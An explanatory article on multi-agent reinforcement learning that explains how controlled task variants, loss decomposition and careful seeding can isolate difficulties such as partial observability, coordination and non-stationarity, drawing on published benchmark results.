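# Isolating the Difficulties of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Controlled Task Variants

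## Learning agents that share an environment, and the difficulties they face

In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Robots on the same warehouse floor are a typical case. This is harder than learning alone because the other agents' behavior changes as they learn, each agent sees only part of the situation, the agents have to coordinate their actions, and the number of combined actions grows very quickly with the number of agents. Most tasks pose all of these problems at once. To measure them separately, some researchers build versions of a task that differ in a single respect and compare how the same algorithm does on each.

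### Learning with one agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The standard model is the Markov decision process. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) defines it by a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states the environment can be in, and A is the set of actions. P gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, R gives the reward for that transition, and γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action.

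A policy maps what an agent has observed to its next action, or to probabilities over actions. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode (one run of the task), with later rewards usually discounted. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

Q-learning, one of the oldest methods, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After each step, with reward r and next state s′, it makes the update

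Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′. The bracket holds the gap between a fresh estimate and the old one, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. With finitely many states and actions and a suitable α, the estimates converge to the correct values, but the proof needs P and R to stay fixed.

Other methods adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely when they turn out better than expected. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular example, limits how far a single update can move the policy and trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected return.

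### Markov games and Dec-POMDPs

A Markov game extends this model to several agents that all see the full state. Zhang and colleagues write it as (N, S, {Aⁱ}, P, {Rⁱ}, γ), where N is the set of agents and each agent i has its own actions Aⁱ and reward function Rⁱ. P and every Rⁱ depend on the joint action, which is the combination of actions that all agents take at one timestep. The reward functions may conflict, as in a contest, or be the same, as in a team.

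In the Robotic Warehouse, a simulator that MARL researchers often use, robots share a warehouse floor. According to *Multi-Agent Learning Environments*, a guide to such simulators, each robot can turn left, turn right, move forward, or load or unload a shelf, and it earns a reward of 1 when it delivers a requested shelf. Suppose two robots can both see the whole floor. The state then consists of their positions and headings, the shelves and the current requests. Each robot has four actions, so there are 16 joint actions. A robot carrying a shelf must keep to the corridors, and if two loaded robots meet head-on in one, the result of moving forward for either robot depends on what the other does at the same moment.

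Each robot in the simulator sees only a 3 × 3 square of the floor around itself. If the robots also share the reward for every delivery, the right model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), in which a team of agents shares one reward and each agent acts on its own partial observations. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines it as the tuple (I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ). I is the set of agents, T corresponds to P above, and R is the team's single reward function. Oᵢ is the set of observations agent i can receive, and O gives their probabilities for a given joint action and resulting state. H is the number of steps in an episode.

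A solution to a Dec-POMDP is a set of local policies, one per agent, each of which may use only that agent's own history of actions and observations. A reactive policy uses only the current observation, while a recurrent policy also carries a learned memory of the past. If a robot passed a requested shelf three steps ago and no longer sees it, a recurrent policy can send the robot back, but a reactive policy has no record of the shelf. Amato notes that reactive policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory, although they do well where the history holds nothing useful.

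Hidden information greatly increases the number of possible policies a team must consider in principle. A team that sees the full state can solve the problem as one Markov decision process over joint actions and give each agent its part of the solution. In a Dec-POMDP, each agent needs an action for every history it might encounter. With two actions and two possible observations, an episode of three steps gives an agent 7 histories and 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies, so a pair of agents has 16,384 combinations. One more step increases the histories to 15 and the combinations to more than a billion. Solving a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP exactly is NEXP-complete, which in practice means roughly doubly exponential effort. However, these are worst cases, and they are a poor guide to how hard a particular warehouse is for an algorithm that never tries to search all policies.

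### Independent learners and centralised training

Four algorithms recur in experiments on this subject. Independent Q-learning (IQL) gives each agent its own Q-function over its own history and runs Q-learning as if the other agents were part of the environment. This would be an ordinary single-agent problem with some hidden state if the other agents had fixed policies, but they are learning too, so the problem changes while the agent is solving it. Versions with neural networks usually add a replay buffer, which stores past experience for repeated training, so the agent also trains on records of how the other agents used to behave.

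Independent PPO (IPPO) trains each agent with PPO, giving both the policy and the critic only local information. Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) is the same except that its critic receives information from the whole team. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* that the critic operates only during training, so the trained MAPPO policies still run on local observations.

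QMIX is a Q-learning method in which each agent has its own Q-function. A mixing network combines the agents' values into one value for the joint action, under the constraint that raising any agent's value never lowers the joint value. Each agent can therefore pick its own best action, and together these choices form the joint action with the highest estimated value. Because of the constraint, QMIX may misestimate joint action values in tasks where the right action for one agent depends on what another does at the same timestep.

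MAPPO and QMIX both use centralised training with decentralised execution, in which training may use all agents' information but the learned policies run on local information only. Centralisation changes the signal the policies learn from and can make it steadier while teammates change. It does not expand what each agent observes during execution, so a warehouse robot with a 3 × 3 window is still limited to that window.

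The extra information does not always help. Amato reports that centralised and decentralised critics are equivalent in theory under mild assumptions and often similar in practice. A critic that sees the true state but not the agents' histories can even make the policies worse, because it cannot represent what the agents have yet to find out. The results of Yu and colleagues are consistent with this. IPPO and MAPPO scored within a few points of each other on most StarCraft battle maps, though on a map with 27 units against 30 the better MAPPO version won 93.8 per cent of its games and IPPO won 69.5 per cent. In the card game Hanabi, where a perfect score is 25, IPPO averaged 24.00 and MAPPO 23.89 with two players, but with five players IPPO averaged 20.75 and MAPPO 23.04.

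The two algorithms in these comparisons differ in the critic's input, not in whether training is centralised. In the usual implementation of IPPO, all agents share one set of network parameters, which is itself a form of centralised training.

### The difficulties, and how surveys list them

Non-stationarity means that the rewards and transitions an agent experiences change over time, here because other agents change their policies. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. Paper is the best reply to an opponent that always plays rock, but it stops being the best once the opponent learns, even though the rules have not changed. Partial observability means that an agent's current observation does not reveal the full state, as with the robot with the small window.

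Coordination is the problem of choosing compatible actions when each agent chooses alone. When two robots meet at a crossing, it may not matter which goes first, as long as they do not both go or both wait. Another difficulty is the size of the joint action space, which grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent has 10 actions, N agents have 10ᴺ joint actions, so ten agents have ten billion.

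Many authors also list credit assignment as a difficulty. When a team shares one reward, an agent cannot easily infer whether its own action produced it. In an example from Maisonhaute and colleagues, one agent walks away from a resource just as its partner collects another. The shared reward is positive, so the first agent becomes more likely to repeat its mistake.

Surveys differ in the difficulties they list. Zhang and colleagues include one that is missing elsewhere, which is that it can be unclear what agents with diverging interests should learn. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, by Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2022), lists computational complexity where others list the number of agents. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats coordination as a separate difficulty, while *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026), a paper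 on factories, lists only three central difficulties.

| Source | Non-stationarity | Hidden information | Coordination | Scale | Credit assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Wong and colleagues | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Maisonhaute and colleagues | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| *Deep Reinforcement Learning* | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
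| *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

Non-stationarity is the only entry common to all five lists. The lists differ partly because they label things differently. Wong and colleagues leave coordination off their list of challenges but count "efficient coordination" among the five groups of solutions. The lists also differ partly because the problems are closely related. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) puts non-stationarity and partial observability under a single heading.

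The problems also worsen one another. Wong and colleagues write that the challenges "do not occur in isolation": an agent with a partial view finds it harder to distinguish the effects of its own actions from those of its teammates. Zhang and colleagues add that an agent learning from samples sees at most some of the others' actions and can hardly reconstruct their policies, so the environment looks less stable to it than to a better-informed agent. According to Maisonhaute and colleagues, adding agents makes all of this worse, because the dynamics shift more, each agent knows a smaller share of the whole, and credit is harder to trace. An experimenter who adds agents only to enlarge the action space therefore changes these other difficulties too.

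### The test environments, and what a score on them leaves open

Six environments come up again and again.

- The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) gives each agent one unit, with a limited radius of sight, in a battle against an army run by the game's built-in AI.
- The Multi-Agent Particle Environment (MPE) is a set of small two-dimensional tasks in which agents move to landmarks, chase one another or send simple messages.
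- In Level-Based Foraging, agents on a grid collect food items, and a pickup succeeds only if the levels of the agents involved add up to at least the item's level.
- In the Robotic Warehouse, robots fetch requested shelves and earn a reward only for a completed delivery.
- Overcooked puts cooks in a shared kitchen, fully in view, where they prepare and deliver dishes together.
- Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players in which each player sees everyone's cards except their own and can give only a limited number of hints.

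Researchers disagree about even the basic properties of these environments. *Multi-Agent Learning Environments* lists SMAC as partially observable, but Amato calls it nearly fully observable. On some SMAC maps, policies that ignore their observations can win.

In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) assigned one "main difficulty" to each environment they tested: non-stationarity for MPE, a large action space for SMAC, coordination for Level-Based Foraging and sparse reward for the warehouse. But the environments also differ in how much the agents see, how often rewards arrive and how many agents take part. Any of these differences could explain a low score in the warehouse and a high one in MPE.

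In the warehouse experiments by Papoudakis and colleagues, with four robots on the smallest map, MAPPO reached a return of 49.42 and IPPO 31.82, while IQL reached only 0.72 and QMIX 0.30. The task combines several difficulties, since the robots see little, can block one another in narrow passages, and are rarely rewarded. Papoudakis and colleagues suspect that large networks over joint observations and actions need more frequent rewards than the warehouse provides. That may well be true of QMIX, but IQL trains no such network and also failed. The PPO methods also trained for 40 million timesteps and the Q-learning methods for only four million, because Q-learning reuses old samples.

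Occasionally a task's design rules out one explanation for poor performance. In the football scenarios that Yu and colleagues used, every agent observes the full state, so hidden information cannot explain why QMIX succeeded in only 8 per cent of episodes in one scenario, against 88 per cent for MAPPO. The gap could still come from QMIX's restricted way of combining values, from stale experience in its replay buffer, or from difficulty finding passes that work only when two players act together. The success rate alone is not enough to tell which of these is responsible.

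## What a controlled task variant is and what its result measures

An experimenter can separate such explanations with a controlled variant, a version of a task that differs from the baseline in one intended respect. For example, the same algorithm might train in two warehouses that are identical except that the robots in one see the whole floor. Any reliable difference in return must then come from the difference in what the robots can see.

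The difference in results may come from the change only indirectly, though, which is why the definition includes the word "intended". A robot that sees the whole floor receives more numbers at every step, so its network has more inputs and more weights to train. The experimenter meant to change only what the robots know, but has also changed the size of the learning problem.

### Four ways to make a variant

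The most direct way to create a controlled variant is to change the rules of the task. Papoudakis and colleagues did this with the penalty game, in which two agents simultaneously pick one of three actions each and both receive the reward assigned to that pair of actions.

| | Agent B picks 1 | Agent B picks 2 | Agent B picks 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A picks 1 | k | 0 | 10 |
| Agent A picks 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
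| Agent A picks 3 | 10 | 0 | k |

An episode has 25 steps, so agents that earn the 10 every time get the best possible return, 250. The games differ only in the penalty k, which is zero or negative, and the best possible return is the same in all of them. With k = 0, all nine algorithms in the comparison reached 250, to the nearest whole number. With k = −25, all nine reached only 50, which is what two agents earn if both pick the safe middle action at every step. Lowering k further, to −100, made no difference.

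A variant can also change what the agents observe. Papoudakis and colleagues ran some Level-Based Foraging tasks with both unrestricted and restricted sight. On a 10 × 10 grid with three agents and three food items, where a perfect return is 1, restricting sight lowered IPPO's return from 0.98 to 0.70 and MAPPO's from 0.99 to 0.72. The return of independent advantage actor-critic (IA2C), a simpler relative of IPPO that uses each batch of experience for a single update, fell only from 1.00 to 0.94. The drop in return therefore depends on the algorithm as well as on the change to the task.

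Third, an experimenter can keep the rules and observations the same and change how the other agents behave or learn. In the predator-prey task of MPE, the predators and the prey normally all learn. Papoudakis and colleagues trained all the agents for 25,000 episodes, froze the prey's policy, and then used this fixed prey in their experiments. They did this to make the task purely cooperative, but one could also run the same predators against a prey that keeps learning and compare the results. A cruder change is to make a partner act at random some of the time, as Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) did in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

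Finally, some researchers keep the task fixed and change the learning algorithm, as a stand-in for changing the task. Multi-agent advantage actor-critic (MAA2C) is nearly identical to IA2C, but its critic receives the state of the environment instead of one agent's own history. With two robots on the smallest warehouse map, IA2C reached a return of 8.18 and MAA2C 8.38. With four robots on a larger map, IA2C reached 6.54 and MAA2C 10.30. Papoudakis and colleagues conclude that information about the whole team matters more with four robots, which often block one another in the narrow passages, than with two, which rarely do.

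That reading is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect. Neither algorithm let the robots see more while they worked, so the figures measure how much one remedy helps, not how much the missing information lowers performance. If the remedy had made no difference, the problem might have been absent or the remedy might have been poor.

The timing of the change also matters. Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025) survey the assumptions behind these algorithms in *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They want researchers to state what changes, when it changes and what adaptation they allow. Li and colleagues trained their agents on undisturbed tasks and introduced noise and random actions only afterwards, so the agents could not learn to cope with them.

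In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested single agents with changes made either after or during training. When they altered a simulated body after training, for example by lengthening the pole that a moving cart has to balance, the trained policy often failed completely. When they altered it from one episode to the next during training, a wider range of alterations slowed learning. A test after training measures how brittle a finished policy is, so researchers have to train agents on a variant to find out how hard it is to learn.

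### Splitting the loss into two parts

A lower return on the variant can mean that the task now offers less, or that the algorithm gets less out of it. Let J\* be the best return that any policies open to the agents could reach, and J the return that the algorithm does reach. The learning gap is J\* − J. Writing J as J\* minus the gap for each version of the task, and subtracting, gives

J(base) − J(variant) = [J\*(base) − J\*(variant)] + [gap(variant) − gap(base)].

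Suppose the best returns are 10 on the baseline and 8 on the variant, and the algorithm reaches 9 and 5. The observed loss is 9 − 5 = 4. The drop in the best return accounts for 2 of this, and the learning gap, which grew from 1 to 3, accounts for the other 2. This split holds for any four numbers and does not identify a cause, but it is useful because a better algorithm could recover at most the part of the loss that comes from the learning gap. In the penalty game, the best return stays at 250, so the whole loss of 200 comes from the learning gap.

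Hiding information can lower the best return but never raise it, since agents that see more can always ignore the extra information. Suppose a robot has time to visit only one of two shelves and gets a reward of 1 if it visits the requested shelf, which is equally likely to be either. A robot that can see the request can earn 1 every time, while one that cannot see it earns 0.5 on average, however much it trains.

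Adding useless actions affects only the learning gap. If a robot gains ten extra actions that all duplicate "turn left", every old policy is still available and no new policy does better, so the best return stays the same. Any loss comes from the extra time the algorithm spends trying the duplicates. Useful extra actions, by contrast, may raise the best return while also making it harder to find.

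The learning gap can also shrink. In the foraging pair above, restricted sight raised the return of MADDPG, an algorithm with a centralised critic, from 0.24 to 0.41. The best return cannot have risen, so the learning gap must have shrunk by at least 0.17. Restricted sight therefore made the task easier for MADDPG to learn, at least with the settings it had.

The raw loss can mislead when a variant changes the reward scale. If the experimenter halves every reward, the best return drops from 10 to 5 and the learned return from 9 to 4.5. The loss is 4.5, even though the same policies are still best and the algorithm still collects 90 per cent of the best return.

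The main practical obstacle is that J\* is known only for small or specially constructed tasks. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues substituted the best return that any of their algorithms reached, and they acknowledge that a better algorithm would change their figures. This substitute can lead an experimenter to attribute some of the algorithm's loss to the task. If the best known return on the variant in the example were 7 when the true value is 8, the experimenter would attribute 3 points of the loss of 4 to the task and 1 to the algorithm, when the task accounts for only 2.

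The best return also depends on which policies the agents can use. A task that requires memory has a lower best return for reactive policies than for recurrent ones, so the same loss can fall under either heading, depending on which class is used for the comparison. Researchers need to state the policy class before they split the loss.

### Forerunners with a single agent

Researchers first built collections of such tests for agents that learn alone. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) introduced bsuite, a set of small experiments that each target a basic ability such as memory or exploration. Each experiment fixes the environments, the number of episodes and the analysis, which produces a score between 0 and 1. The experiments are meant to be targeted, simple, challenging, scalable and fast. An experiment is scalable if the experimenter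 can increase its difficulty smoothly and see where an agent starts to fail.

In the memory-length experiment, the agent sees a signal of −1 or +1 at the first step and must repeat it at step N, where N ranges from 1 to 100. The best possible return for an agent with memory is the same at every N, so any drop in its return as N grows is an increase in the learning gap. A reactive agent, which has no memory, can only guess once N exceeds 1, and the two tested learned nothing beyond that point. An agent with a recurrent network did well up to N = 30 but no better than chance after that, because its training method passed error signals back through only 30 steps.

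The deep-sea experiment tests exploration. The agent starts at the top left of an N × N grid and moves down one row per step, going left or right. Each move to the right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, and the agent earns a reward of 1 only if it goes right every time, so the best return is 0.99 at every grid size. But an agent that moves at random finds the reward with probability 2⁻ᴺ, which at N = 20 is about once in a million episodes, and until an agent finds it, the penalties discourage moving right. Of the three agents that Osband and colleagues compared, only the one designed for efficient exploration coped with large grids.

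The main argument for small tests like these is that they help diagnose failures. Osband and colleagues imagine a team that believes its large system needs better exploration, adds a new exploration method and sees no improvement. Either the method does not work or exploration was never the bottleneck, and another run of the full system may take days and cost thousands of dollars without settling which. A test like deep sea can check the method in isolation. In 2019, running one standard agent through all of bsuite cost less than six dollars. Osband and colleagues compare such tests to the small unit tests that programmers rely on when building large software, because they expect people working on something like championship Go to regard gridworlds as "small fry".

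Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues (2019) object in *MDP Playground* that bsuite does not isolate difficulties well enough, because its environments come from earlier research and already combine several features that the user cannot adjust one by one. The objection is fair for part of the suite, such as the pole-balancing experiment, which Osband and colleagues themselves label with basic learning, credit assignment and generalisation. It is less convincing for memory length and deep sea, where a single number sets the difficulty without changing the best possible return.

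Rajan and colleagues' alternative generates small artificial tasks from a list of settings, including the delay before a reward, the share of action sequences that earn one, random transitions and irrelevant features. Any setting the user leaves out is off by default. In one experiment, an agent had to move a body to a target in two dimensions, and the researchers added dimensions that did not affect the reward. The agent performed worse, although the best possible return had not changed. Runs take little compute, at about 35 seconds for 20,000 steps on one laptop core.

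It is less certain how far a result on such a small task applies to a large one. In one encouraging example, Rajan and colleagues found a clear optimum for how long each action lasts in the toy task, and adjusting this duration in more complex simulations raised returns by as much as 100 per cent in some cases. Still, they expect only high-level insights to carry over and warn against copying hyperparameters from the toy tasks. Their work also does not cover multi-agent learning.

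Dulac-Arnold and colleagues instead added difficulties to existing simulations. They list nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning on real systems and tested eight, using adjustable versions of tasks such as balancing a pole or making a humanoid walk. Delaying the agent's actions or observations by up to 20 steps clearly reduced performance, whereas on most tasks a delay in the reward had to reach about 100 steps before performance dropped much. When they added extra variables of pure random noise to the observations, agents still reached the best performance on three of the four tasks, though in some cases they learned more slowly. They treat partial observability and non-stationarity as one challenge, because a worn motor that the agent cannot observe looks like a change in the environment.

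Later, *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) used bsuite to compare agents that all had the same small network, so that differences in architecture could not explain the scores. *Towards Creating a Standardized Collection of Simple and Targeted Experiments* (2021) proposed similar tests for recommender systems. By contrast, *Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025) offers realistic tasks with large state and action spaces, non-stationarity and partial observability. In multi-agent research, Hu and colleagues complain that authors who advertise a diverse benchmark often don't say whether the differences between its tasks are controlled or comparable.

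### What else can produce the loss

Even when the variant is well designed, part of the drop in performance may come from the hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate or the size of the network. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues chose theirs on the tasks without any added difficulty. Papoudakis and colleagues tuned each algorithm on one task per environment and reused those settings on the environment's other tasks. In Level-Based Foraging, the tuning task had unrestricted sight, so the agents with restricted sight used settings tuned for a different task.

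In the example with returns of 9 and 5, suppose that retuning the algorithm on the variant raises its return there from 5 to 6.5. The loss shrinks from 4 to 2.5, of which 2 is still the fall in the best return, so the learning gap grows by 0.5 rather than 2. Unsuitable settings therefore caused three quarters of the apparent growth. Someone who wants to know how an algorithm copes with an unexpected change may prefer to keep the settings fixed, but the loss then includes the effect of unsuitable settings as well as the difficulty. An experimenter interested only in the difficulty should tune the algorithm with the same effort on both versions.

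A study by Li and colleagues indicates how large such effects can be. They trained three algorithms, MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO (a relative of MAPPO), on 18 tasks involving robot hands, quadrotor swarms, traffic and power grids. Starting from a default configuration, they varied 15 hyperparameters one at a time, using five seeds (starting numbers for the random-number generator) per setting. They then tested every trained team with and without disturbances, which made 82,620 experiments by their count. They used a two-way analysis of variance to compare how much of the variation in performance was associated with each factor. In 9 of the 18 tasks, changing one hyperparameter had a greater effect than changing the algorithm.

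The choice of algorithm may still matter. All three algorithms train a policy with the help of a critic, so they are fairly similar, and the learning rates in the study ranged over a factor of 100, which probably includes some poor choices. A comparison with QMIX or IQL could have turned out differently. But the finding is a serious problem for anyone who tries to isolate a difficulty by changing the algorithm instead of the task. If two algorithms also differ in a learning rate or some other default, the difference in their returns may have little to do with that difficulty.

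In the study, sharing network parameters among agents raised MAPPO's return in one environment and lowered it in another. On a small StarCraft map, the return was 18.62 with sharing and 11.58 without. In a task where several agents control the joints of one simulated body, it was about 12,256 with sharing and 17,261 without. Li and colleagues suggest that sharing makes it harder for agents to learn different roles. An experimenter who gave each agent a different job and left sharing on might therefore blame coordination for a drop in return that the shared network caused.

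The type of network can also make a result misleading. In the memory-length experiment, the agent that succeeded had a recurrent network and the two that failed did not, so the experiment compared networks more than learning algorithms. Rajan and colleagues found a subtler case with one of the agents supplied with bsuite. Its returns rose steadily as they made rewards more frequent, while other agents' returns did not. It turned out that this agent kept taking random actions at a constant rate, whereas the others reduced theirs over time. They also found that a supposedly stronger agent did badly on one set of variants because of a software bug.

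The measured learning gap depends on the training budget, because a variant may slow learning without limiting final performance. The dummy variables, for example, lowered return on the walking task early in training but had almost no effect later. A curve of return against training time shows this better than any single number.

With few seeds, chance alone can produce a drop in return. On a foraging task with four agents and five food items, IPPO's average return over five seeds was 0.67 ± 0.22 (95% confidence interval). If a variant lowered the true average by 0.1, the drop could easily go unnoticed in results this noisy, or the variant could appear to help.

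### How many runs, and how to compare them

Papers in the field have often reported results too loosely for readers to detect such problems. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) reviewed 75 papers for *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* and found that a third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Published results for QMIX on the same StarCraft map differed even when the papers used the same version of the game and the same amount of training.

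The choice of tasks also affected the conclusions. Using the original StarCraft data, Gorsane and colleagues confirmed that QMIX beat value decomposition networks (VDN), a simpler method that adds up the agents' values, across 14 maps. When they picked only six of those maps (two easy, two medium and two hard), the difference in performance disappeared. An experimenter with a dozen variants could accidentally pick a subset that changes the conclusion in the same way, so it is safer to settle the list of variants before seeing any results.

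Their protocol has these main parts:

- Train each algorithm ten times on each task, in independent runs.
- Train for two million timesteps with algorithms that reuse old experience, such as IQL and QMIX, and for 20 million with the others.
- Every 10,000 timesteps, evaluate the current policies over 32 episodes and report the mean return with a 95 per cent confidence interval.
- Evaluate the best joint policy found during training over 320 episodes.
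- Summarise results across tasks with the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores, and calculate its confidence interval by repeatedly resampling the runs within each task.
- Tune every algorithm with the same computing budget, and publish the settings, code and raw results.

Papoudakis and colleagues, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all used five seeds, half the number recommended here.

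The protocol from Gorsane and colleagues suits comparisons between algorithms on the same tasks, but its rescaling step does not suit controlled variants. Before averaging across tasks, they rescale the returns on each task so that the worst result becomes 0 and the best becomes 1. If two algorithms score 9 and 7 on the baseline and 5 and 3 on the variant, their rescaled scores are 1 and 0 on both, which hides the 4-point drop in each algorithm's return. To measure that drop, the experimenter has to keep the raw returns or put both versions on a common scale.

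The confidence interval should also be for the loss itself. This is where paired seeds help. The experimenter runs the baseline and the variant with the same set of seeds, so that as far as possible each pair starts with the same network weights and the same random layout, and then subtracts within each pair. These invented returns show the benefit:

| Seed | Baseline | Variant | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
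| 1 | 9.5 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 9.8 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 8.6 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 9.1 | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| Mean | 9.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

Some seeds give better results than others on both versions, so most of the variation between seeds cancels in the subtraction. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the loss is about 4.0 ± 0.1 with pairing, and about 4.0 ± 1.1 if the experimenter treats the ten runs as unrelated. Pairing usually narrows the interval less in real experiments, because two runs that start identically can soon diverge once the task differs, and some variants change the shape of the network so that the starting weights cannot match. Pairing is still worthwhile because it needs no extra runs.

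## Non-stationarity caused by other agents' learning

An experimenter can try to remove non-stationarity from a task simply by stopping the other agents from learning, without changing the rules. What this variant measures depends on which part of an agent's environment changes when the others learn.

### The effective transition function

Let aᵢ be agent i's action and a₋ᵢ the actions of all the other agents. The rules of the task fix P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), the probability of each next state given what everyone does. An independent learner takes no account of a₋ᵢ, so it experiences an average over the others' behaviour:

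Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

The sum runs over every combination a₋ᵢ, and π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) is the probability that the others choose it in state s. Pᵢ is agent i's effective transition function, and its effective reward is the same average with R in place of P. P and R stay the same throughout training, so π₋ᵢ is the only term that changes. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) identifies the same term in the equation that Q-learning tries to solve.

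Suppose two loaded robots often meet in a warehouse corridor, and robot A can move forward only if robot B backs away. If B backs away 80 per cent of the time, "forward" takes A to the next square with probability 0.8. If B then learns to back away only 30 per cent of the time, that probability drops to 0.3, although the warehouse has not changed.

When each agent observes only part of the state, the other agents act on their own histories, and the probability of each history also depends on their policies. As the agents learn, several terms therefore change at once, and Foerster and colleagues consider these terms intractable to calculate.

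Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, note that an agent's expected return can change while the game and the agent's own policy stay fixed. An experimenter could measure this change directly by saving copies of the partner at several points in training and pairing each with the same frozen copy of the agent. With many agents there are too many combinations to test, so *LLM-Driven Stationarity-Aware Expert Demonstrations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Systems* (2025) derives a bound on how much policy changes in one group of agents can shift the returns of the rest.

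*Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) says that an agent perceives the environment as stationary if its critic receives everyone's observations and actions. By the formula, this is true of the immediate reward and, if the critic has the full state, of the next state, because neither depends on π₋ᵢ once a₋ᵢ is known. But a centralised critic also estimates later rewards, which depend on how the other agents will act then, so part of its target still changes as they learn.

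### A matching game with a shifting partner

Two agents each choose L or R, and both receive a reward of 1 if their actions match and 0 otherwise. At first, one agent's partner plays L 90 per cent of the time, but as the partner keeps learning, this falls to 20 per cent.

| Data the learner uses | Value of L | Value of R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early data only | 0.90 | 0.10 | L |
| Recent data only | 0.20 | 0.80 | R |
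| Equal amounts of both | 0.55 | 0.45 | L |

A learner that weights old and new data equally picks L and earns 0.2 per step, when R would earn 0.8. Its averages are correct, but they do not describe the partner's current behavior.

If a share w of the data is new, the learner values L at 0.9 − 0.7w and R at 0.1 + 0.7w, so R overtakes L only when w exceeds 4/7, or about 57 per cent. After 3,000 steps with the old behaviour, the learner needs more than 4,000 steps with the new one before it switches. A constant learning rate shortens this delay. With α = 0.1, each update multiplies the weight of the old estimate by 0.9, so on average nine updates of each value are enough, however long the earlier history was. However, the estimates never settle completely, because recent random outcomes always affect them.

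*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) sorts algorithms by how they handle changing opponents. The simplest ignore the change, as the equal average does. The next simplest forget old data, as the constant learning rate does. More sophisticated algorithms prepare responses to particular kinds of opponent, learn a model of the opponent, or reason about what the opponent believes about them.

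### What can look like a learning partner

A partner that chose at random, playing L 55 per cent of the time throughout, would produce the same average rewards. The learner would again value L at 0.55 and R at 0.45, and in this case L would be the right choice. The two partners' data differ only in order, and the random partner's early and late records look alike.

Partners' exploration is also random, but it comes from the learning algorithm. Many agents choose their best-known action most of the time and a random action with probability ε. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives the probability that at least one of n agents is exploring at a given step as

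1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ,

a formula that *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits to Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat. With ε = 0.1, this is 19 per cent for two agents and 65 per cent for ten. Even with ε = 0.02, it is 4 per cent for two agents and 18 per cent for ten. Matignon and colleagues list this problem separately from non-stationarity, and rightly so, because a constant ε adds noise but no drift.

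But most experimenters lower ε during training, and that does cause drift. A partner that always prefers L plays it half the time at ε = 1 and 99 per cent of the time at ε = 0.02. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Papadopoulos and Psannis, 2026) shows that this drift can mislead a standard statistical test of whether one agent's actions influence another's. When applied to agents from separate runs that had never met, the test reported an influence in 100 per cent of pairs in a social dilemma and 99.95 per cent in a coordination game, simply because all the agents had reduced their exploration over time.

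Some drift remained after Papadopoulos and Psannis excluded the period when exploration was falling. In the social dilemma, 95.7 per cent of the agents' action series were then stationary with one learner, but only 43.7 per cent were with four. In the coordination game the share was 56.8 per cent. The drop from one learner to four is what one would expect if learners keep changing their behaviour in response to one another. However, these figures describe behaviour and don't measure how much the drift reduced reward.

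The environment can also drift, for example if the warehouse floor becomes slippery. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this from changes in teammates' policies, since either can shift the effective transitions. Freezing every partner's policy distinguishes the two causes, because any remaining drift must come from the environment. Unlike the floor, partners respond to the learner, so what B learns in the corridor depends on what A has been doing there.

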